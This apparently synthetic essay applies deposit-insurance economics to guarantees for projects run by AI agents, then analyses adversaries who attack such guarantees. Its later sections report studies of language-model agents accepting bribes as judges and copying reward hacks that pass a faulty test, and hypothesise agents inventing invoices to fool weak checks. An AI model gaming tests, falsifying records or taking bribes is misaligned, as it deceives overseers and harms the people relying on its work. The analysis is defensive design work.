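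Without insurance, depositors who understood the risk would demand 115 in the good case to make up for getting only 85 in the bad one, so the owners would average 5 again and gain nothing by gambling. An insurer could also remove the gain by charging 7.5 more for the riskier loans. A flat premium rewards risk because the bank pays the same whichever loans it chooses.

The standard option formula extends this to assets that can take any value. With an interest rate of zero, the guarantee is worth

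G = D × Φ(−d₂) − A × Φ(−d₁),

where d₁ = [ln(A/D) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

D is the bank's deposits, A is the value of its assets, and σ is their volatility, meaning how much their value fluctuates over a year. T is the time in years until the insurer next examines the bank, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For deposits of 100 and one year, the formula gives these values:

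| Volatility of assets | Value of the guarantee, assets of 105 | Value of the guarantee, assets of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Less than 0.01 | Almost 0 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 2.06 | 0.95 |

The fair premium for a bank with assets of 105 and a volatility of 5 per cent would be 0.45. If the bank then doubled its volatility but still paid 0.45, it would get cover worth 2.06. The bank gains less from this if its owners have more of their own money at stake.

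In *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance*, Acker and Jacewitz applied the formula to four stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a constant value, usually one dollar. The estimated annual price of insuring a dollar's worth ranged from almost nothing to nearly 13 cents, depending on the issuer and the date. If projects between AI agents vary as much, a single premium would be far too low for some and would drive others away.

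A venture close to failure has the strongest reason to gamble, because it has little left to lose. Ruud (2007), in *The Fair Value of the Federal Deposit Insurance Guarantee*, assumes that banks increase the volatility of their assets by 60 per cent once their capital falls below the required level. Nobody can measure this increase with much confidence, so Ruud chose the figure to match the default rates of similarly rated companies. A database project one contributor short might similarly admit a last-minute partner without checking its records.

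### Staying and checking in the database project

Suppose each agent can check its partners' records at a cost of 0.5, and that doing so reduces the project's chance of failure by 10 percentage points. With a guaranteed payment of *g*, an agent that stays gets 3 + (6 − *g*) = 9 − *g* more from success than from failure. A check is therefore worth 0.1 × (9 − *g*), which is more than its cost only if *g* is below 4.

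But with the uniform belief described earlier, no single payment makes an agent both stay and check. An agent needs a payment of about 4.71 to stay if it does not check, and about 4.83 if it does. A payment of 3.5 would make checking worthwhile for an agent that stayed, but the agent would leave. With a payment of 5, the agent would stay but not check.

Several changes would close the gap:

| Change | Payments that make agents both stay and check |
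|---|---|
| None | None |
| A check costs 0.3 instead of 0.5 | 4.5 to 6 |
| The guarantor pays only agents that checked | About 4.83 or more |
| Three of the ten agents have committed to stay | About 3.7 to 4 |
| Four of the ten agents have committed to stay | 2.75 to 4 |

Making checks cheaper may be the easiest option for AI agents, since a program can test thousands of records in the time a bank examiner takes to read one loan file. The guarantor could also pay part of the cost. With a guarantee payment of 5, each check saves the guarantor 0.5 in expected claims from that agent alone. If the guarantor paid 0.2 towards a check, the agent would pay the remaining 0.3 for something worth 0.4 to it, and both would gain.

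To pay only agents that checked, the guarantor needs better proof than an agent's own log. It could plant a few false invoices among the records and pay only agents that report them. Commitments instead make success look more likely to the other agents. If three agents cannot leave, an uncommitted agent that is equally unsure about the other six puts the chance of success at 43 per cent instead of 30, so a smaller payment is enough to keep it.

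These figures assume that each check finds different errors. If one check finds every error, the other nine agents can rely on it, so each agent has a reason to leave the checking to someone else even without a guarantee. The group would then do better to pay one agent, or an outsider, to check for everyone.

### What insured banks did

The most detailed evidence that insurance increases risk comes from eight American states that passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917. The Supreme Court did not allow nationally chartered banks to join, so insured and uninsured banks competed in the same places. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) compares the two groups with each other and with banks in neighbouring states. Insurance raised a bank's deposits by about 31 per cent relative to the comparison banks. It also lowered the bank's cash by 3.5 per cent of assets and its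 capital by 2.6 per cent of assets, leaving less to absorb losses.

Depositors also largely stopped distinguishing between safe and risky banks once their deposits were insured. Uninsured state banks attracted fewer deposits if they had lent out more of their assets or held less capital. For insured banks, these factors made almost no difference to deposits.

The timing suggests that changes already under way at the banks did not lead the states to adopt insurance. Nebraska and South Dakota passed laws in 1909 that did not take effect, and state banks there gained no unusual share of deposits until working schemes began in 1911 and 1916.

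The insured banks grew most where they had the most opportunity to take risks. Crop prices almost doubled during the First World War, and most of insurance's effect on deposits came from counties that grew the crops whose prices rose. When prices collapsed after 1920, so did the insurance schemes, and depositors lost money in every state but Texas. A guarantor that tested its scheme on AI agents with few opportunities to take risks could therefore wrongly conclude that moral hazard was not a problem.

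These schemes were badly designed, with low premiums, weak bank supervision, and no state guarantee. Calomiris and Jaremski cite a 2015 study by Felipe Aldunate that also found faster deposit growth at insured banks, but it found no effect on risk or failures. They attribute the difference to Aldunate's smaller sample, which covered only the year before and the year after insurance began.

Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that explicit insurance made banking crises more likely, especially where coverage was wide and institutions were weak. But a country may introduce insurance because its banks are in trouble. The economist Klueh found evidence of this selection bias and, after correcting for it, concluded that insurance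 had a moderate and, if anything, stabilising effect. *Deposit Insurance Adoption and Bank Risk-Taking* (2013) reports that banks' capital ratios fell by about 15 per cent after countries adopted insurance, but did not change at large banks or at those that already had little capital.

Deposit insurance may make banks riskier in calm years and safer in a crisis. *How does deposit insurance affect bank risk?* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu, 2014) examined 4,109 banks in 96 countries, using the insurance rules in force in 2003 so that later changes could not distort the results. It measured a bank's safety by the size of the loss that would wipe out its capital, relative to the usual fluctuations in its profit. On this measure, banks in countries with generous insurance were about 38 per cent less safe than others from 2004 to 2006, but about 25 per cent safer from 2007 to 2009.

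Anginer and colleagues conclude that the overall effect was negative, because the harm in calm years was larger than the benefit in the crisis. This gives a loss of safety in a calm year the same weight as one in a crisis, when a bank is much more likely to fail. On the other hand, crises make up half of the sample, which is more than their usual share of years. Some countries in the group counted as uninsured also had insurance, because a country counted as insured only if it had an explicit scheme and depositors had recovered everything after its last bank failure.

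Banks can also get extra cover through a private network that splits a large deposit among its members so that each piece stays below the insurance limit. In *The Economics of Market-Based Deposit Insurance*, Kundu, Purnanandam and Kim (2024) compared banks that belonged to such a network before the crisis of March 2023 with banks that did not. Total deposits grew by about 5 per cent over the year at network banks and by less than 1 per cent at the others. Kundu and colleagues also report that network banks took on more interest-rate risk: 64 per cent of them widened the gap between the maturities of their assets and debts, compared with 58 per cent of the others.

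This is modest evidence of moral hazard. Securities growth was 2 percentage points higher at network banks, but holdings shrank in both groups, by between 5 and 6 per cent at network banks and by about 7 per cent at other banks. Some of the difference may also reflect the need to invest new deposits rather than less care. In a second comparison, banks that joined the network around the time of a 2018 rule change also held more securities and had larger maturity gaps after the crisis.

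### Limits, premiums and supervision

Insurers have long tried to keep the insured careful by leaving them with part of the loss. A deductible makes them bear the first part of a loss, and a cap makes them bear everything above a limit. As Park (2023) explains, the cap on deposit insurance is meant to give large depositors a reason to discipline banks, and some countries use coinsurance, under which every depositor bears a share of the loss.

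In the database project, the deductible must be more than 2 to make checking worthwhile at the original cost of checking, but no more than about 1.29 to keep the agents from leaving, so no deductible does both. A deposit that an agent forfeits whenever the project fails would not help, because it has the same effect as a larger deductible. A deposit that the agent forfeits only if its own records turn out to be false would encourage care without penalizing the agent when others leave.

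Caps have a similar drawback in banking. Large depositors discipline a bank mainly by threatening to withdraw their money, but carrying out that threat can destroy the bank. In March 2023, large depositors withdrew within hours.

Premiums based on risk avoid this conflict if the guarantor can measure the risk. Suppose the guarantor of the database project promises a payment of 5 and charges agents that skip the check 0.5 more, which is the expected cost of the extra claims. A check then saves an agent 0.5 in premiums, on top of the 0.4 it is worth to the agent directly. The total of 0.9 equals what a check was worth without a guarantee, so the agent has as much reason to take care as it did then.

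In practice, deposit insurance premiums only partly reflect risk. The United States replaced its flat premium with one based on risk groups in 1993 (Shoukry, *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard*). But *How Do Government Guarantees Affect Deposit Supply?* (Flanagan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) finds that premiums still do not fully reflect changes in the value of the guarantee. Banks supply more insured deposits when they become riskier, because the subsidy is then larger.

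Choosing what to measure is also difficult. In 2025 the Dallas Fed raised the possibility of treating banks in deposit-sharing networks as safer when setting premiums, because their depositors are less likely to leave. But Kundu and colleagues' results suggest that these banks may take more interest-rate risk. A guarantor that gave AI agents a discount for staying in past projects could make the same mistake, because an agent may have stayed in all of them without checking anything.

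An insurer can also watch the venture and close it before losses grow. Ruud describes deposit insurance as a put option that the insurer can force the bank to exercise. If the insurer could measure the bank's finances accurately at every moment, it could close the bank as soon as its debts exceeded its assets, and the guarantee would cost almost nothing. In Ruud's model, supervisors check once a year, and by the time they close a bank, its debts exceed its assets by an average of 9 per cent.

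Anginer and colleagues found that supervision made a large difference. They measured how much banks' shares fell on the worst 5 per cent of days for their country's stock market. Generous insurance added 0.6 percentage points to the average fall in calm years where supervisors had weak legal powers, but had no clear effect there in the crisis. Where supervisors had strong powers, it reduced the fall by 1.2 points in the crisis and had no clear effect in calm years. However, strong legal powers do not guarantee good supervision, and countries with strong supervisors may differ in other ways.

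Supervision also costs money. Ruud estimated that a five-year guarantee of all FDIC-insured American banks was worth about $4 billion, while the FDIC's operating costs over the same period were about $4.5 billion. The guarantor of a small AI project might also spend more on supervision than on claims. It would have an advantage over a bank supervisor if it could test records as they arrived. If it stopped a failing database halfway through, when each firm had lost 3 instead of 6, it would owe at most half as much. But if it stopped projects without paying for the work already done, agents would have a new reason to leave early.

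### How much cover is best

A guarantee can be worthwhile even if it makes agents less careful. Suppose all ten agents stay under a guarantee but do not check the records, and the database fails 15 per cent of the time. If we count the guarantor's payments as a cost, the project is worth 3 × 0.85 − 6 × 0.15, or 1.65, per agent. If each agent spent 0.5 on a check and the project failed only 5 per cent of the time, it would be worth 2.05. Carelessness therefore lowers the project's value by 0.4 per agent, but without the guarantee all the agents would leave and gain nothing. The guarantee does more harm than good only if the unchecked project fails more than a third of the time.

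Insured banks may also take risks that benefit other people. In *Deposit Insurance & Bank Lending*, Rogers studied the 1980 increase in the American deposit insurance limit. When the insured share of bank funding rose by 10 percentage points, business loans rose by 2 to 4 per cent of assets, and the number of local businesses and employees rose by 4 to 8 per cent. Business loans are riskier than the liquid securities that banks tend to buy with uninsured deposits, but some of these loans financed new firms.

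Agarwal (2024), in *Optimal deposit insurance in a macroeconomic model with runs*, tries to find the best level of coverage for the American economy. In the model, depositors may panic, and bankers take less care when insurance makes runs less likely. As coverage rises from zero, bank failures first become rarer because there are fewer runs, then more common because banks manage their risks less carefully.

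Insuring 67 per cent of deposits, the average from 1984 to 2006, reduces the share of banks that fail in a panic from 7.6 to 0.8 per cent. In normal times it raises the share that fail from 0.16 to 0.19 per cent. Panics happen in only about one year in 25, so the small harm occurs much more often than the large benefit, and the government must pay for bank failures in normal years too. The best level of coverage in the model is 58 per cent of deposits.

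That level depends on how attentive depositors are. In the main version of the model, 5 per cent of depositors watch for trouble and may withdraw early. If 10 per cent are this attentive, the best coverage rises to 73 per cent, because runs do more damage. This suggests that projects between highly attentive AI agents may need more protection than banks do. If banks must instead fund 10 per cent of their assets with the owners' money, up from 8 per cent, the best coverage rises to 78 per cent. Stronger safeguards against risk therefore allow a more generous guarantee.

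The percentages themselves do not apply to AI agents, because they describe the share of all deposits that falls below an insurance limit, and an agent often cannot withdraw only part of its stake.

### Whose care declines

In banking, insured depositors stop watching their banks, and bankers take more risk. Each firm in the database project is in the position of both depositor and banker, because it judges its partners' records and supplies its own. A guarantee could make it less careful about both.

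The firm, as the agent's principal, is the most likely source of moral hazard because it receives the payment if the project fails and also decides which partners to accept, how much computing time to spend on checks, and when its agent should withdraw. The banking evidence supports this, since bank owners in a similar position took more risk. How strongly firms that use AI agents would respond is conjecture.

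The agent itself could become less careful if it learns from payoffs that include the guarantee. With a payment of 5, a check costs 0.5 and brings in only 0.4 on average, so a program that keeps whichever action earns more would tend to stop checking. Anand and colleagues' learning programs stayed invested in worse conditions when they lost less from a default. Those programs had no option to check anything, so extending the result to checking is an inference.

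A language model that does not learn during the project may not respond to the guarantee, just as most of the models in Huynh and colleagues' game responded little to changes in the stakes. The guarantee would then make the model neither less careful nor more likely to stay. Worse, the word "insured" in a prompt could lead a model to skip checks even though the payment has no effect on whether it leaves.

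The model's developer receives none of the payment, so any effect on it would be indirect. Firms that lose money when an agent fails have a reason to switch to a more reliable model. If a guarantor covers those losses, the developer may lose fewer customers and have less reason to fix the fault. Calomiris and Jaremski measured a similar effect in banking, where insured depositors stopped favouring banks with more capital. Whether this would happen with AI developers is also conjecture. A guarantor could respond by charging more for projects that use a model with a poor record.

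To separate these effects, researchers could give agents the database project with an optional check that costs 0.5, raise the guaranteed payment from 0 to 6 in steps, and count how many agents check at each step. If agents respond to their own payoffs, they should stop checking when the guaranteed payment reaches about 4. In a second version, people who keep the earnings could write the agents' instructions after reading the terms of the guarantee. If checking declined only in the second version, the moral hazard would come from the principals, and the guarantor should aim its premiums and conditions at them.

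## Adversaries who attack the guarantee

Most theories of bank runs assume that depositors want to protect their own money. An adversary will accept a loss to make the project fail, so offering it compensation has no effect. A guarantee can still help against adversaries, but only by keeping the other agents in the project.

### When some agents always leave

Suppose the ten agents in the invoice-database project know that one of them is an adversary that will leave whatever the others do. The project still needs eight contributors, so it can spare only one of the other nine. An ordinary agent with the uniform belief described earlier now puts the chance of success at two in nine instead of three in ten. It therefore needs a guaranteed payment of about 5.14 to stay, up from 4.71. Each further adversary raises the requirement:

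| Known adversaries | Chance of success under a uniform belief | Payment needed | Confidence needed in a promise of 6 | Reliability each ordinary partner needs if there is no guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 4.71 | 79% | 77% |
| 1 | 22% | 5.14 | 86% | 85% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 5.57 | 93% | 94% |
| 3 | 0 | The project fails at any payment | – | – |

A guarantee helps keep a group together while it can still succeed, but it becomes a loss for the guarantor once too few agents remain. With three adversaries, only seven other agents are left, and the project needs eight. A full guarantee still makes staying worthwhile for those seven, so the guarantor pays them 42 in every round. The three attackers give up only 9 in total, the 3 each would have earned from a successful project. Without the guarantee, the seven would have left at once and lost nothing.

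Adding spare members helps more here than raising the payment. If the group recruits three reliable agents, it again has ten ordinary members and needs eight of them, so the payment falls back to 4.71.

The guarantor will rarely know how many adversaries a group contains. Suppose a group has either none or three, and that everyone would leave without a guarantee. Covering the group for one round produces a joint gain of 30 if there are no adversaries and a loss of 42 if there are three, so it is worthwhile on average if the chance of three adversaries is below about 42 per cent. If the project runs for ten rounds and the guarantor stops paying after the first failure, the possible gain rises to 300 while the possible loss stays at 42. Cover is then worthwhile on average if the chance of three adversaries is below about 88 per cent.

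This stop rule assumes that the attackers strike in the first round. It also lets them end a sound group's cover by causing just one failure. The guarantor could instead exclude the agents that left and renew the cover once the group had replaced them, provided the attackers could not return under new names.

### Panics, false identities and false claims

The easiest attack is to frighten the other agents. An adversary could report that the records are corrupt, or leave early and make sure everyone notices. A full guarantee is a good defence against this, so the attacker would do better to spread doubt about the guarantor. If one known adversary has already left, the others need to be 86 per cent sure that a promise of 6 will be kept. Placing the money with a third party addresses these doubts but ties up the full 42.

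One large participant can make a panic more likely even if it doesn't want to destroy the project. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) models a currency crisis in which one large investor and many small ones each decide whether to sell. When the large investor is present, the small ones sell in better economic conditions than they otherwise would. This effect can be small or absent, depending on how well informed each side is, but it becomes much stronger when the large investor can signal its decision to the others. A firm with several agents in one project could have similar influence. The organiser could collect all decisions to stay or leave and announce them together, which would remove the signal but give the group less time to replace anyone who leaves.

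In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) tested what one disruptive agent can do in groups of four language models that shared a resource such as a fishery. The disruptive agent followed one of six strategies, including "panic buying", in which it took too much early, as if it feared that the others would. Groups of GPT-4.1 mini lasted all twelve rounds without such an agent and an average of 5.2 rounds with one. These are older models, and because the resource ran out from overuse, the result does not show how often panic spreads to other agents.

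An adversary can also pose as several agents, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. A single firm that registers three of the ten agents can make the database fail. The guarantor could check who owns each agent and limit each owner to one agent. That would shut out developers who cannot or will not identify themselves, and it wouldn't stop an attacker from hijacking agents that belong to honest firms.

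False claims are tempting even to firms that don't want the project to fail. Suppose three firms submit worthless records that cost them nothing. If nobody notices, the project fails while ten firms appear to have stayed, and the guarantor owes 60 instead of 42. The three firms collect 18 between them, twice what they would have earned from honest work. The guarantee therefore gives selfish agents a reason to sabotage the project if the guarantor cannot verify their claims.

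If a check catches each false claim with probability *d*, and a firm that is caught forfeits a deposit *D*, cheating earns 6(1 − *d*) − *Dd* on average. That is less than the 3 from honest work when *d* exceeds 3/(6 + *D*). The guarantor therefore has to catch more than half of all false claims if there is no deposit, and more than a quarter if the deposit is 6. But deposits deter only firms that care about the money, ten deposits of 6 lock up 60 while the project runs, and an honest firm could lose its deposit if its records disappeared in transit.

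A cap on payouts limits the guarantor's loss, but attackers can exploit the cap too. Since a failed project never has more than seven genuine stayers, the guarantor might cap its total payments at 42. If three false claims get through, ten claimants share the 42 and receive 4.20 each. An agent needs 4.71 to stay, so agents that foresee this will leave.

Attackers could also exhaust a pool that covers many groups, even if its reserve is large enough for random failures. In the pool of 100 groups described earlier, 24 attackers could make eight groups fail by placing three agents in each. The reserve would then be too small to keep agents in the other 92 groups, while the attackers would forgo a total of only 72.

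### What a few liars cost a selfish group

Standard work on fault tolerance in computer networks assumes that every member except the malicious ones wants the system to work. Aiyer and colleagues' model, mentioned earlier, includes selfish members as well as malicious and altruistic ones. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) describes a related approach by Eliaz, which requires rules that ordinary players will follow even though some others are faulty and the planner doesn't know how many or which ones. In the database project, a payment slightly above 6 meets this requirement for up to two faulty agents.

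Moscibroda and colleagues measure the damage with what they call the price of malice. It compares the total cost to ordinary players in the worst equilibrium with malicious players to the cost in the worst equilibrium when everyone is merely selfish. Their example is a grid of computers, each of which can pay 1 for antivirus software or risk a loss of *L*. A virus starts at a random computer and spreads through unprotected neighbours. The malicious computers falsely report that they are protected.

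Suppose 10,000 computers are arranged in 100 columns of 100. Protective software costs 1, an infection causes a loss of 100, and every computer in every second column is protected. An unprotected computer can catch the virus only if the virus starts in its column, so it has a 1 per cent chance of infection and an expected loss of 1. That equals the price of the software, so nobody gains by changing, and the total cost is 10,000.

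Now put one liar in each of nine consecutive protected columns. The liars connect ten unprotected columns into a block of about 1,000 computers, each with a 10 per cent chance of infection, and the total cost rises to about 19,000. With eighteen liars it rises to about 44,500, so doubling their number nearly quadruples the extra cost. In general, with *b* liars and *s* ordinary computers, the price of malice grows in proportion to

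1 + *b*²/*L* + *b*³/(*sL*)

until there are about *L*/2 liars. After that, they can connect all the unprotected computers.

This calculation assumes that the ordinary computers do not know about the liars. If they know how many liars there are and prepare for the worst case, more of them buy protection. Selfish computers normally buy too little, so the presence of liars can lower the total cost. Moscibroda and colleagues call this the fear factor.

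In the database project, by contrast, the cautious response to fear is to leave. Fear would help the project only if it led firms to check their partners' records, since one firm's checks also benefit the others. A full guarantee would remove both the fear and that benefit.

The virus game also has no equivalent of the third attacker in the database project, whose departure ends the project at once. In both cases, though, money has no effect on the attackers. Moscibroda and colleagues conclude that often the only solution is to keep malicious players out, or at least keep their number small.

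### Limiting what an attacker can take

An agent can also protect itself by cooperating only while its average reward stays above a threshold, as in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017). A selfish partner then does better in the long run by cooperating, but the method offers no general protection against a partner that tries to destroy value.

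*Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proved that no agent can have both complete safety and full cooperation. In the paper's stag hunt, two cooperators get 1 each and two deserters get 0.25 each. A lone deserter gets 0.75 and its partner gets nothing. An agent can secure 0.25 a round by always deserting, and it risks that amount each time it tries to cooperate.

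Suppose an agent will accept a total expected loss of at most ε compared with always deserting, and has so far earned *W* more than the safe payoff. Its chance of cooperating in the next round can then be at most

(ε + *W*) / (*P* − *S*),

where *P* is the payoff when both desert and *S* is the payoff of a deserted cooperator. With a limit of 0.025, the agent can cooperate with a probability of 10 per cent in the first round. If its partner deserts, the limit is used up and the agent stops cooperating. If its partner cooperates, the agent earns 0.775 on average, or 0.525 more than the safe payoff. It can then afford to cooperate with certainty. Even if the partner deserts from then on, the agent ends up no more than 0.025 below the safe total.

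Gains from small risks can therefore cover larger risks later. Roman and colleagues show that the number of rounds needed to reach full cooperation grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. If each unit risked earns one unit in the following round, reducing the acceptable loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds about ten rounds.

They also trained learning programs on 100 rounds of this stag hunt, where the safe total is 25:

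| Type of agent | Score with its own kind | Score against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| Cautious, with no initial budget for losses | 27.0 | 24.9 |
| Cautious, with an initial budget | 73.4 | 24.6 |

The initial budget lowered the cautious agents' score against the adversary by about a quarter of a point and raised their score with each other by 46 points. They still did worse together than ordinary learners did. The method also requires an agent to know its safe payoff, and it lets a partner keep an unfair share of the gains as long as the agent gets at least that payoff.

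A guarantor could provide such a budget by covering one failure of the database project and offering further cover only after collecting enough from successful rounds to fund it. If it collected half of each successful round's gain of 30, three rounds would raise 45, enough to cover the next failure. Attackers could cause one loss of 42 at the start, but they would have to help the project succeed before they could cause another.

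### An adversary that waits

A patient adversary might accept those terms. In *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (Hirota, 2025), the adversary's payoff is the difference between what two players could earn by cooperating and what they earn after cooperation collapses. It receives this payoff only once, when it triggers the collapse, so it has a reason to wait while the project becomes more valuable. In each period it can trigger the collapse, spend resources to keep cooperation fragile, or do nothing and come back later.

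In Hirota's numerical example, a collapse destroys 4 now but would destroy 5 if the project grew. Causing it costs the adversary 0.2 while the players remain in a fragile state, where both cooperation and defection are stable. If left alone, the players start giving more weight to each other's payoffs, and the cost of causing a collapse rises to 0.4. Keeping them in the fragile state costs 0.1 per period, and the adversary values a payoff one period later at 95 per cent of its current value.

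If the project has a 75 per cent chance of growing in each period, the adversary does best to pay to maintain the fragility and strike once the project has grown. This is worth about 4.35, compared with 3.8 for striking at once. If the chance is one in three, the adversary does better to do nothing until the project has grown and then strike at the higher cost, which is worth about 3.97.

Hirota presents the model as an idealised description of a motive, and it offers no evidence that such adversaries exist. Still, it suggests that a guarantor should be careful about treating a long quiet period as proof of safety. Three attackers might deliver good records for a year, then leave after the guarantor has raised its limit. If the limit never exceeded the initial budget plus the premiums already collected, the guarantor's loss would still be bounded. But the firms would lose the future value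 of the project, which is the loss Hirota's adversary wants.

### Bribes and disclosure

Most of these defences need somebody to judge which agents contributed. If the judge is an AI agent, an adversary may be able to bribe it. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) tested this in 4,320 games, each played by five language models. In each of 15 rounds, every player received 10 points and decided how many to contribute to a common pool that increased the group's total earnings. One player, the leader, could fine the others, and they could offer the leader private payments.

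Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna were lenient towards players who offered them payments. When their instructions mentioned only their own earnings, they fined players who contributed nothing an average of 7.7 points, but only 1.8 if those players had offered a payment. Leaders instructed to put the group's earnings first imposed smaller fines but showed the same leniency, with averages of 2.3 and 0.7. In groups running on Claude Haiku 5.5, players hardly ever offered payments, but leaders often fined so heavily that the fines used up much of the gains from cooperation.

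Baltaji and Varshney then replaced one member with an adversary that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point a round. In GPT-5.6 Luna groups with leaders that looked after their own earnings, this reduced the group's total from 84.7 to 72.2 points a round. Showing everyone the past contributions, offers and fines lowered the total further, to 61.2. Five players who contributed nothing would have kept 50 points, so disclosure removed about half of the remaining gain from cooperation.

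When the adversary was present, disclosure significantly reduced earnings in five of the six combinations of model and leader's instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna players could see that paying the leader worked and began to offer more themselves. Claude Haiku 5.5 players did not copy the payments, but they contributed less in some groups.

This is a reason to send delivery records to the guarantor and an outside auditor instead of publishing them to every member. But secrecy could also make members less willing to stay, since depositors in Fu and colleagues' bank experiment seemed more willing to stay when they could see how much others had committed. A compromise would be to publish the total number of valid deliveries without naming who failed to deliver. Baltaji and Varshney's results do not show whether this would work, because they tested only one form of disclosure, in which players saw contributions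 and the leader's decisions together. Their adversary also never changed its behaviour after a fine, and their leaders imposed fines instead of paying compensation.

### Cheating that spreads among those who stay

Some attacks do not make any agent leave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty automatic test. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Agents could see their teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

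In one experiment, rejecting cheats did not stop some agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw one went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents may treat the word "accepted" as permission, or may learn from the cheat a method that passes the test. If they are responding to the word, a guarantor could help by correcting the record. If they are learning the method, it would have to hide the cheat, because a correction still leaves the method there to copy.

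Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Three rounds after the agents first saw it, 30 per cent were cheating, compared with 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Warnings worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. Once someone had accepted it, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

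A payment to stayers would not prevent this, because the agents that cheat have stayed. In the database project, an adversary could submit invented invoices that pass a weak automatic check. If the other agents can see that the check accepted them, they may start inventing invoices too. All ten would then appear to have delivered, but the database would be worthless. The guarantor would either owe nothing, because the project had formally succeeded, or owe 60 once somebody discovered the fraud.

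The evidence comes from one kind of task, and the most detailed tests used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Cheating did not always carry over to new work. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Reports like these are more useful to a guarantor than keeping an agent that copies its neighbours, which is another reason to let an agent that reports a fault keep its claim. The guarantor should also hide each agent's records from the others until it has checked them, so that agents don't copy a successful fraud.
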